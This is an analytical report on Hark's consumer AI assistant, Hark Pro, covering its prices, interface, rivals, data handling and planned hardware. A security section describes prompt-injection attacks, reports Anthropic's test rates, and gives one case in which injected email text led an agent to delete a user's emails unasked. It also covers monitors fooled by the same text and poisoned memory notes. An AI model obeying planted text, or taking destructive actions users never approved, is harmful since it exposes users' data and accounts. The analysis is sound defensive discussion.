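On 30 October, Vargas (2026) reported in *Hark’s free AI assistant arrives on Mac to tackle the errands* that Hark had released a Mac version. It too handles errands through a cloud computer, so it seems to be another way to reach the same assistant rather than an agent that operates the Mac itself. That should be enough for booking a train, but it would be less useful for tidying a folder of photographs, because a computer in a data center can't access files on the Mac unless the app uploads them.

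The October release was slightly late. In May, Hark had promised early access to its platform "later this summer", and in August it said that anyone would be able to try Handoff before the summer was over. Summer ended on 22 September in California, so Hark missed its August promise by two weeks. That is a small slip for a company less than a year old, but it came at a bad time. Meta announced a personal agent called Muse on 8 September, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). OpenAI then introduced its own agents, Dots, at its developer conference, according to Forlini's 29 September report, *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (2026). An August release would have put Hark's assistant ahead of both.

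### Prices and the cost of the free tier

Anyone can use Hark Pro for free up to a limit. According to Wong, the paid plans cost $20 a month for "2x more usage" and $100 a month for "10x more usage". Caplan (2026), in *How I'm Using AI Agents*, describes the $100 plan as "full power", which could suggest extra features. But Vargas, like Wong, says that the paid plans raise usage limits, so subscribers most likely get more use of the same assistant.

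It isn't clear how much more usage paying users get. If "2x more" means twice the free allowance, the $20 plan adds one allowance for $20, and the $100 plan adds nine at about $11 each. If "2x more" and "10x more" are literal, the plans add two and ten allowances, all at $10 each. The equal unit price slightly favors the literal reading, although companies often write "2x more" when they mean double. Neither Wong nor Caplan gives the size of the free allowance, so a user can't tell from their accounts how many dinner orders $20 would cover.

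Agents of this kind are expensive to run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that Dots was at first available only to Pro subscribers partly because it needs a lot of computing. Meta has a free tier for Muse, but its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, told Axios that the paid tiers help cover computing costs.

Hark offered a free tier from the first day with far less money than either company. If each allowance costs Hark the $10 it appears to charge for an extra one, a million free users who each used half of theirs would cost it $5 million a month, or $60 million a year, nearly a tenth of its Series A. Each allowance probably costs less than that, because Hark presumably hopes to profit from its subscriptions, and most free users may hardly use the product. But a popular free tier would still shorten the two years of spending that the round could otherwise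 cover.

### What is on the screen

The home screen centers on a text box, which Hark calls the composer, where the user types requests as in any chatbot. The background is a picture, such as clouds or a sunset, meant to feel calm and reflect the user's surroundings.

The more unusual parts are on the left. A stack of proactive cards suggests things the user might want to do. According to Wong, a card might point out that a colleague is waiting for an approval, or offer to check the user in for a flight or upload receipts to Ramp, a service for business expenses. Each card needs a decision and presumably goes away once the user has made it. Panels, which are below or beside the cards, are essentially widgets that display information chosen for that user without requiring a decision.

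Hark's persistent memory determines what appears in the panels. It learns over time what the user does, likes and dislikes. For example, someone who takes the same train every weekday might get a panel with its departure time without asking. Hark restricts the memory in some regions.

When a request requires a website, Hark Pro starts Handoff on its cloud computer, and the user can do something else. The composer, cards and panels are mostly for deciding what to do, and Handoff then does it. A well-designed card makes a task easier to start, but the task won't get done if Handoff fails.

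Hark's most ambitious example combines all of these parts. A user asks for a movie ticket, and Hark Pro finds good seats. It then looks into parking, offers to reserve a space at the nearest garage, and sends the QR code for the entrance. Hark says each step comes when the user needs it, rather than all at once.

The timing is hard because a QR code gets lost among other messages if it arrives two days early and is useless at the barrier if it arrives ten minutes late. The software has to store an unfinished plan, attach a time or an event to each remaining step, and change the plan if the user switches from the seven o'clock showing to the nine o'clock. It also has to complete at least two separate jobs, the ticket and the parking. If each succeeded as often as Handoff's tasks did in its two public tests, both would succeed between 47% and 95% of the time. Wong couldn't confirm that Hark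 Pro can do any of this but was willing to give it the benefit of the doubt for now.

### How an email could become a card

Hark hasn't fully explained how its cards work, but what Wong saw and the way such software usually works suggest a plausible account. For example, a hotel might email a $212 receipt after a business trip, and Hark Pro might offer to upload it to Ramp.

1. The user connects an email account and other services to Hark Pro. This is documented, and the cards depend on it.
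2. Hark's software learns that a new email has arrived. This is inferred. An email provider can notify an app about new mail, or the app can check every few minutes.
3. A model reads the email and decides whether it calls for any action. It is documented that the suggestions come from the user's connected data. The details are inferred, such as the model picking out the hotel's name, the date and the amount.
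4. The software looks for context in the user's memory and calendar. This is inferred. If the calendar shows a client meeting in the same city, the stay was probably for work, but if it shows a family holiday, there should be no card.
5. The card appears in the stack on the left. The stack is documented. It is inferred that the software first compares the receipt with other possible suggestions and puts the most urgent ones on top.
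6. The user accepts, and Handoff opens Ramp's website and uploads the file. Wong saw Handoff carry out a request typed into the composer, so it is an inference that a card starts it in the same way. Hark may instead have a direct connection to Ramp, which would be quicker and more reliable.
7. The software records that it has dealt with the receipt, so that it doesn't suggest the same thing tomorrow. This is inferred too.

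The third step probably determines whether people keep using the cards, because most email requires no action. Suppose someone receives 100 emails a day and five need a response. A model that catches 90% of those five and wrongly flags 5% of the other 95 would produce an average of 4.5 useful cards and 4.75 useless ones a day, so more than half of its cards would waste the user's time. If it wrongly flagged only 1%, it would produce about one useless card a day, and 83% of its cards would be useful.

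Hark could make the model more selective, but the model would then miss more emails that matter. A useless card takes a second or two of attention, while an overlooked bill may lead to a late fee, so showing too many cards seems better than showing too few. But a person who dismisses useless cards all week may stop reading them and miss the bill even though its card was on the screen. Hark could learn from dismissals which suggestions a particular user doesn't want. This is a good use for persistent memory, though it is unclear whether Hark Pro does it.

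### Chowdhury's case for a graphical interface

Abidur Chowdhury told Wong that today's chatbots resemble command lines, the text-only screens where people used to type exact instructions to copy a file or start a program. Apple's original 1984 Macintosh made computers much easier for beginners by letting them use a mouse to point to pictures of files and menus of commands. Chowdhury finds it "hilarious" that using AI still mostly means typing into a chatbot and reading its response. He wants Hark to give AI a graphical user interface, or GUI, and to "build the mouse" for it.

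The comparison is partly right. Command lines were difficult mainly because people had to use the exact wording and nothing on the screen showed them what they could ask for. Language models have largely solved the first problem, since a chatbot can process a request in almost any form, even misspelled, but they haven't solved the second. A new user looking at an empty text box can't tell that the assistant could check in for a flight or follow up on a refund, and will probably ask it the sort of thing people already ask search engines.

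Cards help with this by showing what the assistant can do at a moment when it would be useful, but they are a poor substitute for menus. Macintosh menus list nearly everything a program can do and stay in the same place, so a user can learn them. Hark's software chooses the cards, and they change from day to day. Someone who sees no card about the electricity bill can't tell whether the bill has been paid or the model has missed it.

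A GUI also gives people direct control. If users drag a file into the wrong folder, they see the mistake immediately and can undo it in a second. With Handoff, the user gives an instruction and waits several minutes for the result, which is closer to delegating work to a person than to using a mouse. DoorDash's app is already a good interface for ordering a sandwich, with photographs, prices and a button for each item. Hark's product is most useful where the existing interface is bad, or where a job requires using too many interfaces.

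Wong was not convinced that Hark had changed much. The product was still mostly a prompt box, and the proactive suggestions were "nothing revolutionary", because Google's Gemini, Apple's Siri AI, Samsung's Galaxy AI and an app called Poppy had all offered versions of them. Wong did think Hark's stack of cards felt more like an operating system than the others did and looked like something Apple would design.

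This is a fair criticism of the product, though it doesn't refute Chowdhury's argument. If several large companies have independently added proactive suggestions, the idea is probably a good one, but Hark can't keep it to itself. Google, Apple and Samsung have an advantage because they control the phone's software and can put a suggestion wherever they like, whereas Hark depends on its users to open an app or allow notifications. Chowdhury made much the same complaint in March, when he said AI should be part of a device's base layer, which Hark Pro can't be on other companies' phones.

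Some competitors have chosen a simpler interface. Caplan notes that Instinct, Poke and Slashy work through ordinary text messages or WhatsApp, so users don't have to open another app and using them is like messaging a colleague. Muse also resembles a text thread. Texting is the easiest way to ask for flowers or a taxi, but it is awkward for choosing among twelve flights or a hundred theater seats, because the user needs to see the options. Hark's approach is therefore most likely to succeed with errands that require comparing options, provided that people are willing to visit Hark Pro.

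### What testers have found

Wong's article is the most detailed account of Hark Pro, but it describes a brief demonstration over a video call, in which Chowdhury used his own account. His sandwich order took several minutes, but Wong accepted that the agent would be more efficient than a person for a complicated search, such as finding a suitable dentist. The demonstration shows that Handoff could complete one errand of Chowdhury's choosing while a journalist watched, but it is little evidence of how often the product works for a new user.

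Caplan's evidence is better because it comes from normal use. In late October, Caplan was testing twelve agents and named Hark as one of three early favorites, along with Dots and an email agent called Slashy. Caplan praised Hark's "standout design" and found it reliable for shopping and reservations. It had also coordinated a tricky travel itinerary and made the booking on Amtrak's website, which Caplan calls clunky. That booking adds to the evidence from tests like Online-Mind2Web, which mostly leave out real purchases.

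Still, this is one booking, and Caplan calls the findings early impressions and gives no count of attempts or failures. Caplan has no obvious financial reason to favor Hark. The links to Slashy and another agent, Town, contain a referral or invitation code, but the link to Hark does not.

Hark promotes its product as proactive, but everything Caplan praises it for is a task that a user would normally ask for. Caplan's examples of agents acting unprompted come from Hark's competitors. Dots, which Caplan used several times a day, found an appointment in a buried email and warned that it was missing from the calendar. Another agent, Thine, sent a reminder about an important email that Caplan had forgotten to send. Hark's cards may have been just as helpful, but neither Caplan nor Wong describes a card alerting its user to something they would have missed.

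Hark doesn't appear to have published user numbers for Hark Pro. The most useful number would be the share of cards that people accept after the first month. A large number of sign-ups would be much less informative, because people can try the product for free and then stop using it.

### The competition

By December, Hark Pro had several direct competitors. The table's details on Hark Pro come from Wong and Vargas, those on Muse from Axios, and those on Instinct from Caplan. The details on Dots come from Caplan, Ortiz, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, Keverenge's *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (2026) and Bonifacic's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* (2026). A dash means these sources give no details.

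| Assistant | Monthly price | Access | Actions | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hark Pro | Free, $20 or $100 | Web, iOS, Android, Mac | Suggests tasks; uses websites on a cloud computer | Learns habits and preferences; restricted in some regions |
| Dots | $20 (ChatGPT Plus) or from $100 (Pro) | ChatGPT, worldwide | Works on standing assignments; signs in to websites; buys with approval in the US | Learns preferences; remembers past conversations |
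| Muse | Free, $20 or $100 | Web, iOS, Android; US only at launch | Uses a browser the user can watch; asks before sensitive actions | – |
| Instinct | Free to start | Text message or phone call | Orders groceries, books trains, sends flowers | – |

Anthropic's Claude Duet is harder to compare. It was released on 23 October, the day before Caplan's article, and Caplan mentions it mainly as a sign that the major AI companies are adding the abilities that specialist agents have.

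Meta's Muse is the closest match to Hark Pro. It has the same three prices, which Meta announced four weeks earlier, and also runs a browser on a virtual machine in the cloud. Wang expects the vast majority of people to need only the free tier. Hark therefore can't win many users from Meta on price, at least in the United States.

Dots has become a more serious competitor since October. When Hark Pro launched, a personal subscription that included Dots cost at least $100 a month, while Hark had a free tier and a $20 plan. On 2 December, OpenAI added Dots to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20. Ortiz reports that efficiency improvements made this possible. For $20, a person can now get either Dots with the rest of ChatGPT or a larger allowance of Hark Pro. Hark is still available for free and Dots isn't, but another efficiency improvement could let OpenAI offer Dots for free too.

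Dots may also be ahead in offering unprompted help. In OpenAI's example, a TV drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The agent detects the drop, checks the store's price-match policy and, if the user approves, requests a refund. This requires monitoring the store's prices long after the purchase, whereas the Hark cards that Wong describes mostly respond to something already in the user's accounts. OpenAI's account of its own product deserves the same caution as Hark's movie ticket example. Keverenge reports that OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses, so a user could copy one into an email conversation about dinner plans.

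In May, Adcock argued that the big labs had left a gap in personal AI for consumers. Within six months, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all released a personal agent, and the gap had mostly closed by the time Hark had something to sell. These companies apparently agreed with Adcock that people would want such a product. Hark's product now has to be better than those of companies with more computing power and hundreds of millions of users. Caplan's praise for its design and bookings suggests that it can compete on quality, for now.

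Websites could also limit what all these agents can do. Resy, a restaurant reservation service, has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios. This could affect Hark users, since booking reservations is one of the tasks Caplan found Hark reliable for.

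## Trusting Hark with accounts, payments and memory

Hark Pro has to read a user's email to suggest a train trip, and it has to act as that user to book the trip on their Amtrak account. In The News International's *Your new AI agent wants your passwords, should you say yes?* (2026), Joe Sullivan, Facebook's former chief security officer, says the access that makes these agents productive can also endanger their users. The security experts in that article advise early adopters to limit this access, but a user who connects only a calendar to Hark Pro will get few useful cards.

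### What Hark promises about data

According to Wong, Hark says it will never sell users' data or share it with advertisers, and that users can delete their data at any time. These promises are valuable. Data from an assistant that reads receipts and travel plans would be very useful for targeting ads, and Hark has given up the income from that while offering a free tier.

However, the promises cover less than they might seem to. A company could keep all of them and still train its models on users' errands, let its engineers replay a session to see why a task failed, or send the contents of a page to another firm that runs part of the service. Training matters most because Hark has a strong reason to want the data. Every day, Handoff produces click-by-click records, which are scarce, along with users' corrections. Having this motive isn't evidence that Hark trains on the data.

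Some user data is also difficult or impossible for Hark to delete. Hark can easily erase a note that a user prefers aisle seats. If it had already trained a model on that user's sessions, removing their influence would be much harder and might require retraining the model. Hark cannot delete information that Handoff has given to others, such as an address in DoorDash's order history.

Anyone about to connect an email account should check Hark's privacy policy and terms to see whether the company trains on user data by default, how long it keeps screen recordings, how soon it deletes data from backups, and whether it stores passwords or signed-in sessions. Enterprise DNA pointed out in August that Hark had yet to explain how companies should treat a virtual machine that holds all their employees' sessions and connected accounts. Hark promised more details on security and privacy when the product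 came out, according to VentureBeat.

### Where the work happens

Hark Pro does its browsing on a remote computer, not the user's device, although press reports disagree about this. Hark said in its August press release that Handoff operates its browser through "a dedicated virtual computer", which both Wong and Vargas place in the cloud. In Taiwan, 何 (2026) reported in *Hark Pro 亮相主打隱私保護 AI 助理可直接操作電腦* that Hark Pro runs tasks directly on the user's own device to protect privacy. Hark's own description should settle the disagreement, though some smaller part of Hark Pro may run on the phone or Mac.

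When Handoff opens an inbox or a clinic's booking page, the contents are on a server that Hark runs or rents. Encryption protects them in transit, but the model has to read the page to use it. People who chose Hark Pro because they heard their data stayed on their laptop would be mistaken about the most sensitive part of that data.

Running Handoff on a remote computer helps protect the user's own computer. If Handoff downloads a malicious file, the file is saved on a machine that Hark can wipe, not on the user's laptop. Meta's Muse also keeps both the agent and the user's data on a dedicated virtual machine, according to Associated Press' *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026). But most of the danger is to the user's accounts, and wiping a virtual machine can't recall an email or cancel a hotel booking.

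何 also reports that a small window shows what the agent is doing as it works. A user could stop Handoff before it reaches the wrong checkout page, but would save no time if they watched the whole errand.

### Passwords and open sessions

An agent can sign in to a website without ever seeing the password. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Claude can now enter all your passwords for you* that Anthropic's Claude has been able to do this with the user's permission since July. Hale (2026) reported in *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you* that the password manager 1Password released a similar service for AI agents in October. The password manager fills in the login form itself, so the model can't repeat the password later or type it into a fake site.

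This solves only part of the problem. After a successful login, a website gives the browser a small file, called a session cookie, that identifies it as signed in. The browser can then act for the user without the password. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes its own notes, distinguishes between password and session access in discussing OpenAI's August release notes for ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's model never receives the username or password, but the session can stay signed in for later tasks. An agent with an open email session can read and send messages without the password. It can also receive password-reset links for nearly all the user's other accounts.

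If a user's connected accounts stay signed in, Handoff can do tasks such as uploading a receipt without asking the user to sign in again. Signing out after each task would be safer, but the user would have to be available to sign in before every task, including those that Hark Pro suggests. A reasonable compromise is to leave the food delivery account connected, not connect a bank account, and pay with a card that has a low limit.

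### Wrong dates, planted instructions and unwanted purchases

The most common failure will probably be an accidental error, such as Handoff booking a train for 18 December when the user asked for Friday 11 December. The best safeguard is to make the agent stop before completing a purchase and show the user the date, the item and the full price. In October's DoorDash demonstration, it did stop and left Chowdhury to confirm the payment.

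Approving each errand only once takes little time. Suppose someone gives Handoff ten purchases a week, it gets 2.3% of them wrong (the failure rate on Online-Mind2Web), and checking each order takes 15 seconds. In a year, the user would spend a little over two hours checking 520 orders, about 12 of them wrong. If they caught three quarters of the errors, three wrong orders would get through. At WebTailBench's failure rate of 31%, about 160 orders would be wrong, and the user would soon go back to ordering by hand.

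The details on the approval screen matter as much as the button. OpenAI promises confirmation before "consequential actions", such as completing a payment, but Foma notes that OpenAI doesn't say in the release notes that the confirmation lists what the agent entered in the form. If the screen shows only "Pay $84", the user can't see that the agent chose the wrong Friday. People also get used to pressing "approve", especially after fifty correct orders in a row.

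Some of the worst mistakes involve no payment. Hark's August examples included messaging job candidates on LinkedIn, where a message to the wrong person could do more harm than a bad sandwich order. One demonstration with a payment doesn't show whether Hark Pro asks before it sends a message, cancels a subscription or accepts new terms.

Prompt injection is different because it is deliberate. Handoff might be comparing hotels when it reads a guest review containing instructions for AI agents to send the user's contact details to an outside address. A person would find this strange and ignore it, but the model has to infer from wording and context which parts of its input to obey. Ordinary software can keep commands separate from data, but language models have no equally reliable barrier.

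Payment approval wouldn't help in the hotel example, because the attacker wants information and nothing gets charged. A second system that watches the agent might help. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Meta has given Muse a separate agent, Sentinel, which helps stop Muse from doing things online that the user hasn't approved. A second system adds delay and cost, and will sometimes block a harmless action. If it is also a language model, the same text may fool both it and the agent.

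Restricting access is more dependable because it works even when nobody detects the attack. An agent comparing hotels doesn't need the user's inbox, and if it can't open the inbox, a malicious review can't make it forward emails. But strict limits would also mean more interruptions. Hark's movie ticket example depends on moving freely between a cinema, a garage and the user's messages, and the user would have to allow each step.

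The remaining kind of failure is harder to call an error. If a user asks for the cheapest flight to Chicago, Handoff might buy a nonrefundable ticket that leaves at 5 a.m. and changes planes twice. The user would be furious even though Handoff had followed the instruction. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's analysis of agent purchases, explains that a dispute would first depend on whether the agent stayed within the authority the consumer had given it. That authority may be express or implied by a looser instruction, such as to order the regular groceries every Sunday. The looser the instruction, the more discretion the agent has and the weaker the customer's complaint.

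Spending rules can reduce this problem. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's instructions in a digitally signed "Intent Mandate", which can include a price limit, preferred merchants and whether the purchase must be refundable. A "Cart Mandate" then confirms the specific purchase. A proposal published in Fortune (2026) would have the retailer check the signed rule at checkout. If the user had forbidden purchases, the sale would fail even if the agent had full access to the account. This is a stronger protection than an instruction in the agent's prompt, because it still works if the agent loses track of the instruction or is manipulated into ignoring it.

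A rule requiring refundable tickets would have prevented the Chicago purchase. But few people would think to write a rule against 5 a.m. departures until they had taken one, and writing twenty rules takes longer than booking a flight. Persistent memory could help, since Hark Pro might already have a record that the user never flies before 8 a.m.

An agent may also serve its maker's interests. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, warns about conflicts of interest in agents that know a user's preferences and willingness to pay and can buy with stored payment details. Consumer Reports' *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce* asks how to keep agents loyal to users rather than to advertisers or affiliates. Hark's promise not to share data with advertisers doesn't fully address this, because a company could take a commission from a florist without telling the florist anything about the customer. There is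 no sign that Hark takes such commissions. Promising not to accept payment for recommendations would be easy for Hark now and much harder later.

### How often injected text works

*Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reports Anthropic's tests of prompt injection against its browser agent, with 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack. Without special protections, the agent obeyed the injected text 23.6% of the time, and new safeguards reduced that to 11.2%. In one successful attack, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's emails without asking. By November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 against a more persistent attacker, and still called that a meaningful risk.

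Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better, but their results help show the risk to a user. If an agent opens 20,000 pages a year for someone, and one page in 10,000 contains an attack, it meets two attacks a year. At a success rate of 11.2%, there is a 21% chance that at least one works. At 1%, the chance is 2%, which many people would accept for themselves, though among 100,000 users it would still mean about 2,000 victims a year. The share of pages with attacks is a guess, and it would probably rise if agents became common enough to be worth attacking.

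These rates can't be assumed to apply to Handoff, because resistance to injection depends on the model, its post-training and the harness, and Hark hasn't named the model it started from. The August press release included no rate for injected instructions, and it isn't clear whether Hark has published a safety evaluation since. A useful evaluation would report how often attacks succeed when the attacker can adapt to the defenses. It would also report how many harmless tasks the defenses block, since an agent could resist every attack by refusing all tasks.

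### Limits on memory

Vargas reported regional restrictions on Hark's memory. The most likely reason is European data protection law, though this is an inference. OpenAI also left out the European Union and the United Kingdom when it expanded ChatGPT's memory in April 2025.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an assistant can remember personal data, but the company behind it needs a legal basis for using that data. People have the right to see what a company holds about them and, in many cases, to have it erased. The rules are stricter for information about health, religion, politics and sex life, which a company generally can't process without explicit consent or another specific exception.

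An assistant that learns from daily life will collect such information even if nobody means it to. A weekly order from a kosher butcher suggests a religion, and regular trips to a particular clinic suggest an illness. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data can fall under the stricter rules even when it reveals these things only indirectly. The information can also be about other people. The earlier restaurant booking example included a note that a regular guest was allergic to nuts. That is health information about someone who may never have heard of Hark, and the user can't easily consent on the guest's behalf.

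Memory can also make an injection's effects last longer. If injected text causes the assistant to save a false note, such as a new delivery address, the note may affect orders weeks after the agent leaves the malicious page. The best protection is a plain list that shows everything the assistant has saved and where each item came from, and lets the user correct it. Few people will read the list often, so the assistant should also ask before it saves anything that affects money or deliveries.

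### What happens to the data if the company fails

Character.AI, whose users have long and often intimate conversations with chatbot characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It was once worth more than $1 billion, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) that 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats.

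In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, about 3% of that earlier value. Character.AI said when it announced the result that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. The sale still needed court approval.

So people who had confided in a chatbot were about to have their conversations passed to a company they hadn't chosen. This makes business sense, because a companion that has forgotten its users is worth much less. Hark's memory is supposed to be what makes its assistant personal, so it would also be one of the first things a buyer wanted.

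Hark's promise never to sell data might help in that situation. Under US bankruptcy law, if a company's privacy policy forbids it from transferring personal information to outsiders, it can sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or a court approves it after appointing an ombudsman to look at the effect on consumers. But many privacy policies include an exception for mergers, sales and bankruptcies, which largely removes the protection. Whether Hark's policy has such an exception matters more than the wording of its promise to the press.

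Hark is in no obvious danger of failing soon, but Character.AI's fall shows that a high valuation does little to protect users. Anyone worried about a future owner would be safer deleting their data before Hark changes hands.

### Websites that don't want agents

A user can give Handoff permission to use an account, but the company that runs the website may object, as the reservation service Resy has. Hark promotes Handoff for recruiting on LinkedIn, whose user agreement forbids bots and other unauthorized automated methods of sending messages. If LinkedIn enforces the rule by closing a recruiter's account, the recruiter loses a professional network that took years to build, which is a much greater loss than Hark's loss of one customer.

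Websites can also take milder steps against agents. They can demand a CAPTCHA, or block traffic from data centers because few human shoppers connect from there. Handoff uses a cloud computer, so it may be easier to spot than an agent that runs on a laptop at home.

The best-known legal dispute is between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its users. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Comet's agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission while disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should have the same rights as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon accounts, but an appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

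The case matters to Hark because the two companies disagree about whether a customer's permission is enough. If courts decide it isn't, Hark would need agreements with the big shops after all, and Amazon or Walmart would have little reason to offer a startup good terms. Hark could more easily address Amazon's complaint about disguise by having Handoff identify itself, though that would also make Handoff easier to block.

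### Payments in Europe

European law limits what any agent can do at checkout. Under EU payment rules, customers paying online must normally prove their identity with two of three things: something they know, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The approval must also be tied to the exact amount and payee, so approval to pay a florist €40 can't be used to pay someone else €400.

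Handoff could fill the cart for a customer in Paris, but the customer would usually have to approve the payment in a banking app. Exceptions include some payments under €30, repeated payments of the same amount to the same company, and payments to payees the customer has marked as trusted. A weekly grocery order could go through without approval if the customer had marked the shop as trusted, but the customer would then lose a chance to catch a mistaken order before paying.

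For larger purchases, the rule requires approval that a careful agent would ask for anyway, and the agent can't skip it. If Handoff finds the last cheap ticket while the user is asleep, the approval request may expire before morning. The rule also wouldn't catch the train booked for the wrong Friday, because the banking app shows the amount and the name of the railway, and both would be correct.

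## The promised devices

Hark has mostly described its devices by what they will do. In its March launch release, Hark promised hardware that could listen and see in real time. Adcock told Bloomberg there was room for more than one device, and that Hark was working on a family of them "both for yourself and for the home", as Curry reported. In the May funding announcement, Hark added little beyond promising "hardware made for you".

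*Figure AI Founder's New Startup Hark Is Latest to Plan Family*, AllMind AI's automated summary of the Bloomberg interview, adds that the devices will be distinct from phones, wearables and smart glasses. It also reports that Adcock wants them to be so essential that going without one would feel like "a day of lost information". That phrase suggests a device that takes in information all day and keeps a record its owner would miss. Because the summary is automated, it may be imprecise about what Adcock said.

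### What the job ads add

Hark's job ads are more specific. *RF Antenna Engineer*, still online in late November, is for someone to design the wireless parts of a "first-generation consumer wearable/device". It lists cellular, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite positioning, plus NFC, the short-range radio used in contactless payments, and ultra-wideband, which can measure the distance to nearby objects. All of these have to fit in a very small space. With a cellular radio, the device could work without a phone nearby.

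Hark's other job ads describe more of the hardware. *Hardware Engineer, Power* is about portable devices with lithium batteries and wired or wireless charging. *Acoustic Integration Engineer* covers a speaker and several microphones, starting with the company's "first product". A camera is likely, since Hark has promised devices that see. *RF Hardware Engineer* also mentions radio interference from a display, a camera and a charger, but that could be a standard list of interference sources. *Product Design Engineer* lists experience with cameras and displays only as a bonus.

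Two of the job listings suggest that Hark may be planning a gadget with moving parts, though somebody may have borrowed the wording from Figure's ads. In a ZipRecruiter listing for a *Haptics Firmware Engineer*, Hark wants someone to program haptics, meaning vibrations and taps that a person can feel, and "motion control", which usually involves motors. In an ad for the engineer who will build the device's main Android app, Hark compares that app to a single app that "makes the robot do what it needs to do".

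The first product will most likely be a small portable device that people mainly talk to, with its own cellular connection. It could still be a wearable, despite Bloomberg's automated summary, because Hark's own job ad should count for more. But the slash in the ad's "wearable/device" may mean that Hark hadn't decided, or didn't want to tell applicants.

Regulatory filings may reveal details of Hark's devices before the company does. A device with a cellular radio needs certification from the Federal Communications Commission before it can go on sale in the United States. The filings are public, although companies can keep photographs and manuals confidential for a while. So far, the best-known official record is an October 2025 trademark application, which covers voice-controlled devices but doesn't describe a specific product.

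### From "soon after" to 2027

In March, Hark promised devices "soon after" the summer software. By May, it had dropped that promise and gave no timing for them. When Hark Pro came out on 6 October, the company wasn't ready to share anything about hardware, according to Wong. Two days later, 何 reported that Hark planned to launch its devices in 2027.

Only one report gives that year, and it also seems to have been wrong about where Hark Pro runs its tasks. But the year is plausible, and Hark has given no better date. The company's latest product news was the Mac app that Vargas covered on 30 October, and no hardware news followed in November or the first days of December.

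A device released in January 2027 would arrive three months after Hark Pro, which is a fair reading of "soon after", but a December 2027 release would come fourteen months after it, too late to fit that description.

The job ads point toward the later part of the year. Consumer electronics normally go through three rounds of test builds. Engineers first check that the design works, then that it survives use and meets regulations, and finally that the factory can make it in volume. The advertised antenna engineer is supposed to take the product through all three. According to Hark's ad for a *Technical Lead, On-Device AI Inference*, the new hire will recommend the AI chips "our devices are built around". Engineers can't finish a circuit board without knowing its main chip.

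If both jobs were really open in late November and concern the first product, a launch in the first half of 2027 looks very unlikely. If each round takes three months and the first begins in January, the last would end in September, leaving little time to build up stock for Christmas. Hark may be further along, because companies leave old ads up and hire for later products before the first one is finished.

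### What would satisfy Chowdhury?

Abidur Chowdhury, who leads the design of these devices, dislikes much of what competitors are making. In the March interview that PoweredbyAI reposted, he objected to devices that come between people and the world around them. He was also uncomfortable with pins and other gadgets that have cameras.

Adcock's objection to glasses is easy to understand, because they sit in front of the eyes. A pin doesn't block the wearer's view, so his discomfort with pins is probably about other people, since the camera faces whoever the wearer is talking to. A journalist who tried several recording wearables for an article in Egypt Independent often felt awkward asking friends and coworkers for permission to record them.

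A small object that stays in a pocket or on a table could meet both objections. The user would talk to it and hear an answer, or feel a tap when something needed attention. Its camera could sit under a sliding cover and work only when the user took the device out and pointed it at something, such as a confusing parking sign, so other people would know when it was filming.

But such a device would see only occasionally, and Hark has promised an AI that works continuously. Continuous vision needs a camera that faces outward all day, which is close to what Chowdhury dislikes. A device that listens continuously and sees occasionally would be a reasonable compromise, though a pocket would muffle its microphones. In the home, Hark could use a fixed device in a known place, where guests could at least see it, but many people would still not want a camera in their kitchen.

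Chowdhury said only that he wasn't a big believer in "a lot of" current wearable platforms, which doesn't rule out a wearable from Hark. If Hark releases one, whether it avoids his two complaints will matter more than how it is worn.

### A day of listening on a small battery

A device that is always available has to save energy, and listening uses much less energy than transmitting. The rough example below assumes a 1.2 watt-hour battery, about the size in a smartwatch, and round numbers for power use. Real devices vary a good deal.

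| Activity | Power (milliwatts) | Time on a full battery |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for someone to speak | 5 | 240 hours |
| Turning speech into text on the device | 100 | 12 hours |
| Sending sound over a cellular network | 600 | 2 hours |
| Sending video over a cellular network | 2,000 | 36 minutes |

Suppose the owner is awake for 16 hours, spends four of them in conversation, and talks to the assistant for half an hour. Waiting for speech all day takes 80 milliwatt-hours. Sending all four hours of conversation to a server takes another 2,400, twice what the battery holds. Turning the conversation into text on the device takes only 400. Half an hour of live talk with a server adds 300, so the day's total with on-device transcription is 780 milliwatt-hours, or 65% of the battery.

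The remaining 420 would have to power the speaker and positioning and allow for weak signals and an aging battery. It would be enough for less than 13 minutes of live video. A device this small could therefore listen all day but could not run live video for that long. Sending data to the owner's phone over Bluetooth would use much less energy, but the owner would need to carry the phone.

Heat sets another limit, because nearly all the energy a device uses ends up as heat. As a rule of thumb, an object in still air sheds about 10 watts per square meter for each degree Celsius it is warmer than the air. A case 4.5 centimeters square and 6 millimeters thick has a surface area of about 50 square centimeters, so it sheds about 0.05 watts per degree. Sending sound at 0.6 watts would eventually make it 12 degrees warmer than the room. Sending video at 2 watts would make it 40 degrees warmer, which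 is far too hot to wear.

In its job listing for a *Product Design Engineer, Thermals*, Hark asks for someone who can balance performance against battery life, cost and the user's comfort. It also wants experience with heat pipes and vapor chambers, which carry heat away from a chip and spread it through the case. Spreading the heat prevents a painful hot spot, but the surface of a small case still limits how much heat it can shed.

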